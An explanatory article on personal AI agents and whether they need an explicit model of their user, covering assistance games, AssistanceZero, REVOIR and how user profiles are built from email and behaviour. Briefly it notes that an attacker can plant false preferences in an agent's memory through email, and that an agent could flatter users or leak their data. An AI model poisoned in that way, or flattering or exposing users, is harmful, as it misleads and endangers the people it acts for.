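# Personal AI agents and self-knowledge: whether an agent needs a model of the person it acts for

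## What it means for an AI agent to act for a person

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one particular person over time, with access to that person's accounts and records. A chatbot gives answers and leaves any action to the person. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of replying to a colleague's message. A chatbot can help word the reply, while an agent can in principle read the message, work out what the person might want to say and send the answer itself. The person an agent acts for is its user, or "principal" in law and economics. People disagree about what an agent has to know to act well for its user. It may need to know the user's goals, values and history, or only the instructions and approval the user gives it, or it may first need to know its own role and limits.

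The current wave of personal agents began with OpenClaw, an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger that people run on their own hardware or a cheap rented server. According to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, it collected more than 100,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub within its first week in late January 2026. Attention grew when another developer, AJ Stuyvenberg, described how his agent had emailed car dealers over several days and got $4,200 off the price. Most uses are more routine. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, the journalist Mithun MK describes a consultant in Bengaluru who uses OpenClaw to track when his groceries expire and summarise the previous day's important email. Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, does similar work.

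Large companies followed with closed versions, as Gizmodo's *Google Comes for OpenClaw With Gemini Spark* recounts. Google's agent, Gemini Spark, can clear out an inbox, reschedule meetings and reply to calendar invitations, according to the help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse remembers what matters to a person and makes suggestions unprompted. In an example from Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. OpenAI's "dots", released to paying customers three weeks later, learn preferences from past conversations and contact the user only when something needs her attention, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. Spark and Muse ask for the user's approval before they send a message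 or buy something, and dots ask before they change a password, permanently delete data or install software.

### What the agent might carry about its user

A *user model* is a representation of the user's goals, values, habits, history or relationships that the agent consults as facts about someone else. An *explicit* model has a form that people can read, query and correct separately from the agent's behaviour, such as a line of text, "wants to see more of her family", that the user can open and delete. An *implicit* model has no such form. Its information is stored in the agent's weights (the numbers that training sets in its neural network), its memory or its habits of response, so the user can only watch what the agent does and object. Meta lets people tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, which makes most sense for explicit models. Some cases fall in between. For example,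 people dispute whether an agent has a user model if it stores no profile but rereads a year of the user's email before every reply.

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Researchers often write it as π(a | x), the probability of taking action a after observing x. A crude policy might be "decline everything after seven in the evening". A *reward function* assigns numerical scores to outcomes to represent what the user wants. For example, dinner with a relative plus finished work might score 8, finished work alone 5, and dinner with the work undone 2. These scores rank the possible outcomes of an evening but don't specify how to achieve the best one. A policy does specify how to act, though it may not rank outcomes at all.

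Then there is the difference between what a person will do and what she stands for. Her *predicted choice* is what she would probably do, judged from past behaviour. Her *endorsed goal* is what she would stand by on reflection. Often the two agree. Where they come apart, it matters a good deal which of them a designer has put into the mathematics, and designers do not always say. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose long-lived personal agents that represent a user's goals and values across tasks, and they want to judge progress partly by the effort it takes to reach outcomes that users endorse. Their formal objective looks for the policy, and the representation of the user, that maximise the average of

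log π(o | x, I)

where o is what the user herself did in situation x and I is the agent's representation of her. The expression is largest when the agent gives high probability to her actual behaviour, so it measures predicted choice. A side condition requires the representation to produce consistent decisions across different tasks. Consistency does not bring in the endorsed goal either, since someone who regularly turns down her family, and regrets it, would get an agent that regularly turns them down.

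### Two meanings of "self-model"

People who argue about personal agents use "self-model" for two quite different objects.

A *digital twin* is a system trained or prompted to choose as the user would, reasoning in the first person as her. It may draw on exactly the same facts as a user model, but the change in perspective affects what it can conclude. An agent with a user model treats the user as someone else, so it can reason that she will probably say no and regret it afterwards. A twin says no, and anticipates the regret only if she would have thought of it herself at that moment.

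The other object is the *agent's self-model*, which represents the agent's own role, abilities, limits, character and authority. Authority here means the user's permission for the agent to take a kind of action; the legal concept is more complicated. The self-model might record that the agent may read the user's email, may not send any without her approval, and cannot see the paper calendar in her kitchen, but these facts don't describe what she wants.

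The field's terms make it easy to confuse an agent's knowledge of itself with its knowledge of the user. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* keeps separate files for the agent's persona and for facts about the user, and its "identity" file holds the agent's own name. Wu and colleagues use "identity representation" for a record of the user's values, decision style, appetite for risk, and knowledge. MK describes a "soul" file that states who the agent is and what it must not do without asking, and in the same passage says the file makes the agent feel "uniquely its user's". "Self-knowledge" is ambiguous in the same way. Two engineers could agree that a personal agent should begin with self-knowledge, yet one might build a copy of the user's decision habits and the other a list of the agent's permissions.

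### An invitation to dinner

Suppose a user has accepted three of her last ten evening invitations and has told her agent that she wants to see more of her family. On Tuesday her brother writes to invite her to dinner on Friday, when her calendar has work in the evening. She has not looked at her messages all day, but the agent has read the invitation.

Agents already handle requests of this sort. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that when the journalist Casey Newton tried out a dot, it declined a radio programme's request because it clashed with his schedule. A calendar clash may well be enough reason to turn down a radio programme, but it may not be enough to turn down a brother, and four agents could treat his message in four different ways.

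An agent that consults a user model finds that the sender is her brother, that she has said she wants more time with family, that she usually declines, and that Friday's work has no fixed hour. It treats the seven refusals as a habit and the stated wish as an aim, and gives the aim more weight. So it tries to reschedule the work and prepares an acceptance, or proposes Sunday lunch if the work cannot move. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a work trip conflicts with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks earlier to attend. Their agent first looks for a later departure, and brings the conflict back to the user if neither commitment can move. In the dinner case, the model itself could be wrong. Perhaps by "family" she meant her children, or she and her brother fell out in the spring and the agent has no record of it.

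A second agent makes no attempt to represent her goals. It sends her a short question: your brother has asked you to dinner on Friday, when you have work; yes, no, or another day? If she does not answer, it keeps the options open. It might tell the brother that she has not seen his message yet and will reply by Thursday, and it leaves Friday's calendar as it stands. She stays in charge of the decision, at a price, because answering the agent takes her about as long as answering her brother. Wu and colleagues propose a score that makes this price visible,

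AOI = U − λP

where U is the value the agent delivers after its running costs, P is the human effort it demands as a share of what the task would take without an agent, and λ sets how heavily that effort counts. If U is 0.6, λ is 0.5 and the question costs her as much as the reply would have (P = 1), the agent scores 0.1. With no question at all and the same result it would score 0.6. The catch is in "the same result", since without the question the agent may send the wrong answer.

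The digital twin answers as she would. She turns down most evening invitations and has work on Friday, so it sends her brother a friendly refusal in her usual style. Even this simple twin needs a rule for choosing its answers. If its only data is that she accepts three in ten such invitations, and it always gives the likelier answer, it will decline all ten, which is not how she behaves. If it accepts at random with a three-in-ten chance, it will accept about three, though perhaps not the three she would have picked. A more detailed record might help, because she may say yes to her brother far more often than to colleagues. Her remark about seeing more of her family affects the twin's answer only to the extent that it would change what she does this week.

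The fourth agent first checks what it is authorised to send. Suppose she has allowed it to draft replies and turn away salespeople, but has said nothing about relatives. Accepting would commit her evening and declining might hurt her brother, and she has authorised neither, so the agent drafts a reply and holds it for her. Being technically able to reply does not mean it has permission. Google lists replying to invitations among the things Gemini Spark can do, but also describes Spark as designed to ask before it sends communications. A standing permission to answer family invitations would let the fourth agent go ahead, but it would still need something other than its list of permissions to decide the answer.

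On Tuesday evening the second and fourth agents may look alike, since both leave the user with something to decide, but their reasons differ. If both were allowed to answer her relatives and were told that she always accepts her brother's invitations unless she is abroad, the fourth could reply, because the obstacle that stopped it would be gone. The second would still ask her, because it has no view about whether she wants to go this time.

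### Where the positions part

A product can combine these. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that when Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the dots, he compared giving them work to delegating to a chief of staff. A good human chief of staff knows what her employer wants, asks about delicate cases, can write in his voice and knows what she may sign. Wu and colleagues also want a combination, with an agent that represents the user's goals, decides as she would and seeks further authorisation when needed. The dispute is over which of these an agent needs, and which should take priority when they conflict, as they do over Friday's dinner.

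Supporters of an *explicit user model* think the agent needs a readable account of the person, separate from itself, and should reason from that account. Supporters of *action without a model of the user's goals* think that following instructions, getting approval and keeping the person's options open are enough, or are safer than guessing what the person wants. Supporters of the *digital twin* want the agent to reproduce the person's own way of choosing. Those who *start from the agent's knowledge of itself* think the agent should settle its role, authority and limits before it relies on any picture of the user.

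Much of the disagreement is about whether competence already implies a model. If an agent cannot reliably act well for someone without carrying information about her goals, then an agent "without a model" has one that nobody can read, and choosing between the first two positions means choosing whether the model should be readable. It also matters whether goals can be inferred from behaviour. Seven refusals fit a woman who dislikes dinners about as well as one who is overworked. This is a serious problem for an agent that has to know her aims, but a smaller one for a twin that only has to predict her next answer. The accuracy of such models has to be measured, and a system can do well on people like her while getting her wrong. Finally, an agent that knows how badly she wants her brother's good opinion may choose better on Friday, but it could also use that knowledge to flatter her, or pass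 it on to a stranger who asks in the right way.

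## The case for giving the agent an explicit model of its user

An agent that relies only on its instructions can follow them exactly and still get the wrong result. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe a user who tells her bank's chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot takes the shortest route and pays immediately from her checking account, which empties the account and triggers overdraft fees she cannot cover. They call a stated goal misaligned if some sequence of actions achieves everything the person asked for without achieving everything she wants. Most everyday requests fit that definition. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value of Information* that "book a flight to London" leaves out the budget, the departure time and how the traveller feels about layovers, and that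 a more capable model cannot work these out from the request alone.

Supporters of an explicit user model think that only a model of the person's goals can fill such gaps. Some would also let the agent delay an instruction on the basis of that model. Wu and colleagues imagine a user who has told her agent to buy an investment. The market then moves, and the purchase would now take her portfolio past a limit she has chosen. They want the agent to pause the order and check with her, even though her last instruction was to buy.

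An agent that relies on asking its user questions still has to notice that something is missing and have some idea what it might be before it can ask a useful one, and language models don't do this reliably. Sikes and Sreedharan gave several open models planning puzzles in which an assistant knew only some of a person's goals and had to name the rest, using the person's own plan as a clue. None of the models asked a question unprompted, though the prompts requested an answer and did little to invite questions. In its best domain, the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, named 75% of the hidden goals but got the full set right in only 56% of puzzles. In a harder domain, it named 55% of the hidden goals and got the full set right in only 15% of puzzles. When the models were told to ask and another language model answered in the person's place, performance rose substantially in some domains.

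### Assistance games

The usual mathematical form of this position is the *assistance game*. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it under the name in their title. There are two players, a human and a robot, and the robot can just as well be a personal agent. The game consists of:

- a set of states of the world, s, and a set of actions for each player;
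- transition probabilities, which fix how likely each next state is after the two players act;
- hidden reward parameters, θ, which describe what the human wants and stay the same throughout the game;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which scores the human's action a_H and the robot's action a_R in state s;
- a prior, P₀, which gives the probability of each starting state and each θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

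At the start, only the human learns θ. The robot knows the prior, which gives the probability of each thing people might want. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The robot then uses the human's action to update its belief about θ.

The robot has a reason to ask the user what she wants because it is scored by her reward and doesn't know what that reward is, so no rule has to tell it to be curious or to defer to anyone. On average, an honest answer can't make its choice worse, since the robot can keep its original plan if the answer gives it no reason to change. A question is worth asking only if its expected benefit outweighs the trouble it causes. A robot that is already certain of the reward gains nothing from asking, so supporters of this approach want the agent to have a model of the user's goals and to remain unsure of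 it.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone and infers the reward function that would explain her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to correct two problems with using this older method for assistance. First, a robot that sees her drink coffee every morning and adopts the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for her. Second, the method relies on the human acting as though no one were watching, but a person with a helper often has good reason to change her behaviour to teach it.

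"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a person does better by choosing actions that teach a robot what she wants. She makes two office supplies while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let θ be the value she puts on each paperclip and 1 − θ the value she puts on each staple. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more, which are worth 45.9 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Similarly, a user who knows that her agent learns from her calendar might accept a family dinner partly to show it her priorities.

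They also prove that at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. An agent that plays this game perfectly can therefore reduce everything useful in years of email to a set of probabilities over what she wants. This is probably the most direct mathematical support for a user model. It doesn't show that the agent must store those probabilities in a form she can read, and whether competence requires even an implicit model is a separate question with its own theorems.

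The proof also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version of the game in which the human and the assistant start without a common language and must learn to communicate by watching each other act.

### Should the agent ask about dinner?

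Designers were weighing questions against actions well before assistance games. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, illustrated the approach in 1999 with LookOut, a Microsoft system for scheduling meetings. Lecture slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, give the rule behind it. If p is the chance, on the evidence so far, that the user has a certain goal, then

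expected value of an action = p × (its value if she has the goal) + (1 − p) × (its value if she doesn't)

The system computes this for every option, including doing nothing, and picks the option that scores highest. Dong and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language-model agents. They define the value of a question as the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now. The agent asks the question if that value exceeds the burden of asking.

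The invitation from the brother shows what a user model adds. Suppose the right answer to him is worth 10, the wrong one −10, and interrupting the user costs 7. She has accepted three of her last ten evening invitations, so an agent that goes by her record alone puts the chance that she wants to go at 0.30. Its options are then worth:

- decline: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4
- accept: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4
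- ask: 10 − 7 = 3

The agent declines without asking her. Now suppose it also considers her remark that she wants to see more of her family, and judges that she'd be four times as likely to say this if she wants to go on Friday as if she doesn't. The odds that she wants to go rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 0.63. Accepting is now worth about 2.6, declining about −2.6, and asking still 3, so the agent asks.

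Her stated goal made the agent unsure enough to interrupt her instead of sending a confident refusal, as it would have before, but it didn't persuade the agent to accept.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. With these payoffs, the agent asks only when the chance is between 0.35 and 0.65. If it took her remark as 5:1 evidence, the chance would be 0.68 and it would accept without asking. If the penalty for interrupting her were only 2, asking would be worth 8 and the agent would ask whether or not it knew about her family goal. The user model makes a difference here because the penalty for interrupting her is high. This may well be normal for an agent that handles many things at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that rely on the same person, where each question leaves her less able to help with the others. The penalty also changes through the day, because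 the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, as *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes from earlier experiments.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that the answer to a question has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's belief, its authorisation, or the value of its later actions. Authorisation matters separately from belief because an agent that is sure its user wants to go to an event may still need her permission to say so.

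### AssistanceZero

For years assistance games remained toy problems, because finding good policies under uncertainty about the human's goals takes enormous computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and loosened the assumption that the human acts rationally. Even so, most published games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with more than 10^400 possible goals.

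The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, the block-building computer game. A human and an assistant build a house together on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the plan. Both gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake. The assistant needs little knowledge of the plan for some tasks, such as digging out a foundation whose outline the human has already marked, but much more to add decorations.

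Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method that adjusts a policy directly according to the reward it earns, but it hardly worked. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so the rewards mainly discouraged it from building at all. They think PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the human was building and how to help from a very noisy signal.

AssistanceZero separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. Its neural network reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs. Two come from AlphaZero: a policy, which suggests actions, and an estimate of future reward. The third predicts the goal, as probabilities for the type of block at every position in the finished house. The fourth predicts the human's next action. To evaluate a possible move, the program searches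 ahead, sampling the human's responses from its predictions and averaging the reward over the houses she might be building. It then trains the policy to match the results of this search.

The first test used a simulated human, trained to imitate real players, and houses that the assistant had not seen in training.

| Assistant | Share of the house the assistant built | Building actions by the human | House completed |
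|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 70.8% |
| PPO, basic version | 0.0% | 203 | 71.6% |
| PPO, best of four versions | 7.2% | 191 | 74.1% |
| AssistanceZero | 27.0% | 158 | 79.8% |

Two further tests help explain the gap. When the researchers removed the network's memory of earlier moves, the assistant's share fell to about zero, as one would expect if it helps by inferring the plan from what the human has done. When they kept the memory but switched off the search after training, so that the policy picked each action without consulting the predicted house, the share stayed at 27.3%. So predicting the goal explicitly seems to have been important for learning to help, but the trained assistant could rely on the implicit model in its network. This is good evidence that an assistant should learn about goals, but weaker evidence that it should consult a readable model of them each time it acts.

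Sixteen people then played with the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, and with an actual expert. They weren't told which helper they were playing with. On average, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks itself.

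A personal agent's job is harder than the one in the game in at least two ways. Every house in the game stayed fixed, and the game could score any block against it exactly. The players also had the plan in front of them, so they never had to work out what they wanted. A woman who wishes she saw more of her family but keeps turning down dinners has no such plan for anyone to check against. It is also disputed whether her goals can be inferred from her behaviour at all.

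### From blocks to requests

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends the assistance game to agents that work in ordinary language. In its method, REVOIR, a language model writes several hypotheses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. The model then simulates answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its next action. It asks a question only if the expected improvement over acting immediately outweighs the burden of asking. Because the hypotheses are plain sentences, they form a fully explicit model of the user, and the user could read one and delete it.

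ADAPT is a set of simulated cooking tasks in which the user has preferences she hasn't mentioned, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. On these tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asks, by around six percentage points. Without the examples, it only matched that agent, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions. The hypotheses therefore saved the user a lot of effort in both cases, and the extra accuracy came from knowing something about what people tend to want.

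REVOIR also accounts for corrections the user may make without being asked. In the dinner example, suppose that a correction carried the same penalty of 7 as a question and fully repaired the damage. Declining at once would then be worth 10 − 0.3 × 7 = 7.9, because she would have to step in only three times in ten, while asking first would still be worth 3. That seems right for a draft she can see before it goes out, but less convincing for a refusal her brother has already read. In a test on ambiguous questions with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this trade-off, and they generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased. Language models played the users in all these experiments, and REVOIR looks only one step ahead.

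### The argument for an "identity layer"

AssistanceZero and REVOIR model what a person wants from the task at hand, but neither retains information about her from earlier tasks. Some developers argue that an agent trusted with many small decisions needs something more durable, which they call an "identity layer". This is a compact account of how a person reasons, what she puts first when her commitments conflict, and what she won't accept. The agent would keep it from one task to the next, and she could inspect and correct it.

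Stored facts alone might not be enough. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent's memory covers only part of a person's life, that her preferences vary with context, and that her behaviour may be inconsistent. They want the agent to infer her values and how she makes trade-offs, so that it can handle cases her records don't cover.

A related argument is that nobody can represent a person neutrally, because the same facts can be interpreted in different ways. Two doctors, for example, may diagnose the same symptoms differently. If an agent doesn't interpret its user's email as she would, it will interpret it some other way, probably closer to how an average person would, while still acting in her name. This argument is persuasive for agents that make decisions for their users. It is weaker for an agent that passes a message on to its user with a short question, although even that agent has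 to judge whether the message is worth an interruption.

*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tries to measure the benefit. Gulaya, who builds a product of this kind, split each of 14 out-of-copyright autobiographies in half. From the first half, software wrote a "behavioral specification" of around 5,000 words on how the writer tends to reason and react. A language model then predicted how the writer would respond to situations from the second half, and a panel of five models scored the predictions against the text. On average, the specification improved the predictions and nearly eliminated hedged answers. It produced most of the benefit of supplying the full first half, with about a twenty-fifth of the text. It helped most with people the model knew little about from its training, which would include almost every user of a personal agent. It sometimes made answers worse when a question required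 recalling a particular fact. As a check, Gulaya also gave the model other people's specifications, and he concludes that the gain comes from having the right content about the right person.

An autobiography is likely an easier source than a mailbox, because it is a polished account by someone who has decided what his life was about. The drop in hedging could also have drawbacks as well as benefits, since the agent in the dinner example did well because it was unsure.

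### When the model is wrong

Critics object, with some reason, that a wrong model does more damage than none, but in the dinner example the serious harm comes from overconfidence in the model. Suppose the user and her brother fell out in the spring, the agent has no record of it, and the real chance that she wants to go is 0.20. An agent that knows only her record of refusals declines, which is worth 6 to her. An agent that always asks gets 3. An agent that treats her remark about family as 10:1 evidence puts the chance at 0.81, values accepting at 6.2, and accepts without asking her. At the real chance of 0.20, accepting is worth −6. An agent that took the same misleading remark as 4:1 evidence would also have been wrong about her, but it would have asked, and got 3.

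The experiments also suggest that an agent does worse when it is wrongly confident about the person. An agent that infers goals from behaviour needs some idea of how the person turns goals into actions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), what the robot learns from one action depends explicitly on its picture of the human's whole policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational their robot expected the human to be when she demonstrated a task. The robot did best when it expected her to be roughly sensible, with some mistakes, and worst at the extremes. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from watching her, and if it expected perfection, too many different goals fitted the same behaviour.

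Laidlaw and colleagues found something similar when they trained assistants alongside several kinds of simulated human. The worst assistants were those trained with the two simulated humans that pursued their goals almost perfectly. Those two had built 96% and 97% of a house after five minutes, when real people had built 42%. A bad assistant can also be worse than no assistant. One PPO version did so much damage that its own contribution was −14.4% of the house, and the pair finished 62.4% of the job, while the simulated human alone finished 70.8%. That version had been trained to predict the goal, though the experiment doesn't show that wrong predictions caused the failure.

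However, REVOIR offers some evidence that a user model can be somewhat wrong and still be worth having, at least if the error is about how attentive the user is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the simulated user brush off a fifth of the requests for clarification with replies like "Just go with your best guess", which REVOIR's user model did not allow for. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when its first answer was final, and it was the most accurate or very close to it when users could correct it. An error about what the user cares about may do more harm.

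Supporters have two further replies. First, an agent without a model of this user will often fall back on assumptions about users in general, which can be just as wrong about her and which she can't see. Second, she can correct an explicit model, for example by adding to the entry on family that it doesn't include her brother at the moment. The second reply is stronger, but it depends on her checking the entry. Her brother may already be expecting her on Friday by the time she does, since most people probably won't check their agent's notes until something has gone wrong.

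Keeping the agent unsure protects her only against mistakes it has thought of. By the rules of probability, a possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever evidence comes in. REVOIR partly avoids this by having the language model propose new hypotheses as the conversation goes on, but something has to prompt the model to do so. If the agent never considers that a quarrel might explain her refusals, it will keep reading them as a sign of overwork, however many it sees.

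## How a model of a person is built from preferences, behaviour and relationships

A user model can go wrong when the agent collects, interprets, retrieves or updates information. If the user and her brother quarrelled by phone, her agent may never receive a record of it. If one of them mentioned the quarrel in an email, the agent might store the email but fail to connect it with Friday's invitation, or it might keep treating the quarrel as current long after the two have made up.

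### From an observation to a claim

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that covers all of these steps. Their general user model is a list of plain sentences about a person, each with a confidence score. Language models do most of the work of adding to it:

1. The system records an observation, such as a screenshot or an email, with its time and source.
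2. It checks whether the user would expect it to keep this kind of information. A work email about a conference should get through, and a banking password shouldn't.
3. It proposes claims. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the claim that the user is invited to a wedding gets a confidence of 1.0. The claim that he needs to buy or rent a suit is a guess and gets 0.4. Each claim keeps a link to the observations behind it, a short explanation, and an estimate of how fast it will go out of date.
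4. It searches the list for earlier claims on the same subject.
5. It rewrites the old and new claims together and scores the result again.

The last step can produce claims that go beyond the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the system starts with the claim that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence score of 6 out of 10. After he sends such recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system revises the claim to say that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, and raises the confidence score to 10.

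Searching also involves a judgement about time. The system multiplies each claim's relevance to the search by

exp(−2 × α × age in days)

where α is the claim's own rate of decay. Even at α = 0.1, the lowest value on the scale, a claim keeps only a quarter of its weight after a week and about a four-hundredth after a month. If the user said a month ago that she wants to see more of her family, the remark would practically vanish from the results unless something had renewed it. Applications can switch the decay off, but then last spring's quarrel counts as much as yesterday's reconciliation.

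To test the system, Shaikh and colleagues had 18 people run it on their last 200 emails and judge a sample of its claims. They rated 76% as correct, including every claim with a confidence of 10. Without the search step, accuracy was about the same, at 73%, but the confidence scores were much less reliable. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 if the claim is right, 0 if it is wrong), rose from 0.17 to 0.36, where lower is better.

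The Brier score of 0.17 is only slightly better than the 0.18 that would have come from giving every claim a confidence of 0.76. In a second trial, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They rated 79% of the sampled claims as correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that would have come from giving every claim a confidence of 0.5. Most of the error came from too little confidence. For an agent that asks when it is unsure, underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but it also makes the agent interrupt its user more than it needs to.

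### Stated preferences and corrections

Explicit preferences, which the user states directly, need the least interpretation. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that these preferences are informative but sparse, so most systems also infer implicit preferences from behaviour.

Even a direct statement of preference needs a scope and a date. *HabitusMem* (2026), a design for agent memory, stores beliefs about the user along with where each one applies and whether it still holds. It notes that simpler memories that overwrite old entries lose the difference between a preference that has changed and one the user has only withdrawn. For example, a user who tells her agent to stop suggesting dinners with her brother may no longer want to see him, or she may want to arrange the dinners herself. If the agent deletes its entry about her wanting more family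 time, it can't tell these cases apart later.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) distinguishes a user's preferences from what she has accepted, revised or limited in conversation with the agent. For example, a user who loves family dinners may have agreed last week that the agent should keep her Fridays free for work until the end of the month. An agent that stored only her preferences could break that agreement by scheduling a family dinner on one of those Fridays.

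Corrections are probably the most valuable evidence, because they show where the model was wrong. Shaikh and colleagues' assistant, Gumbo, turns a thumbs-down into a sentence recording that the user disliked the suggestion, then treats that sentence like any other observation. This is simple, but it means a language model determines how much the objection counts relative to the other observations.

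### Traces of behaviour

Data from calendars, messages and screen activity are plentiful and take the user no effort to provide, but their meaning is often unclear. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ComBodied Agents*, give the example of an older person who misses a dose of medication. She may have forgotten it, been confused, had side effects or decided not to take it, and each reason would require a different response. They want the agent to record what it observed, how it got the information, which interpretation the evidence supports and what remains uncertain. In the dinner example, the agent should record "declined seven of ten evening invitations" as an observation and "dislikes evenings out" as an interpretation, so that it can drop the interpretation without losing the observation.

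Inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour can take a lot of evidence. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built profiles for 200 test users from more than a million social media events over 30 days. To protect privacy, the data mixed the histories of about ten real people at a time. Nearly 64% of the events were skips, where someone scrolled past a post. A skip might mean that the person disliked the post or was busy, so the system ignored skips unless many similar ones came close together.

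For each of the other events, a language model suggested up to three preferences that might explain it, and the system then searched the rest of the history for support. An explicit action, such as a like, counted as one point, and an implicit one, such as a long look, counted as half a point. A suggested preference needed 20 points of explicit evidence or 50 points of implicit evidence (equivalent to 100 long looks) to enter the profile as a long-term preference, and three points to enter as a short-term interest.

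Jiang and colleagues tuned these thresholds to their own data, but any agent faces the same trade-off. Ten replies to dinner invitations would never reach 20 points, so a system this strict would learn nothing about the user's evenings, while one that draws conclusions from ten replies will also pick up many passing whims. Frequency is a poor guide to importance, because the decisions that matter most to people tend to be rare.

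Some traces aren't about the user. One participant in Shaikh and colleagues' email study found a fairly confident claim about his interests that came from a phishing message. An attacker could deliberately plant a false preference by sending an email.

### The people around the user

To handle the brother's invitation well, the agent needs to know that he is her brother, what their relationship is like, and what she has promised him. Ding and colleagues propose separate records for relationships (family, carers, doctors, colleagues) and for goals and commitments, including promises. OpenClaw's optional file about the user has a place for relationships. An agent can also work out relationships from messages. One of Gumbo's users was impressed by a plan for moving house that took account of who his roommate was and what the two could afford, even though half of their conversation wasn't in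 English.

Agents are worse at judging when a relationship calls for action than at acting when asked. Jiang and colleagues tested whether agents would notice, unprompted, that a close friend's message had gone unanswered for some time, and tell the user without exposing the message's contents. Eight combinations of model and memory scored between 32% and 56%. The same systems scored between 59% and 78% when the user asked for a reply to a friend. The agent also has to keep track of whose preference a choice reflects, since a gift bought for a friend is weak evidence of the user's own taste. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), an earlier test in the same series, found that models did worse on questions that required distinguishing the user's preferences from someone else's.

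Building such a model means keeping records about people who never agreed to it. If the brother wrote to his sister about his divorce, her agent can store that as a reason to be gentle with him. *Digital Voodoo Dolls* (2021) points out that software can build a user model without the explicit consent of the person it describes. The brother isn't even a user, and he has no way of knowing the entry exists, though his sister can open the file and delete it.

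The privacy check in Shaikh and colleagues' system takes into account whose data an observation contains, but it decides by predicting what the *user* would want. Participants flagged 7 of 180 claims as violations of their own privacy preferences. One participant was surprised to see friends named, but nobody asked the friends what they wanted. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, accept that a user can't consent on behalf of bystanders, and add that agents that interact may reveal things about people who never shared any data. Storing only what the agent needs for its task would be a partial remedy. For example, the note "She answers her brother herself" would keep the agent from sending the wrong reply without recording the divorce.

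### Text files, memories, rewards and weights

The simplest user model is a text file. OpenClaw keeps one about the user, along with daily notes and a longer-term memory file distilled from them, according to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*. If a file is short, the agent can read all of it each time, so nothing relevant in it is left out. But the file has to be kept short, usually by a language model, and summarizing easily loses the conditions attached to a preference. Shaikh and colleagues' claims with confidence scores are a more structured version of the same idea, and an application can ignore claims that score below a certain level.

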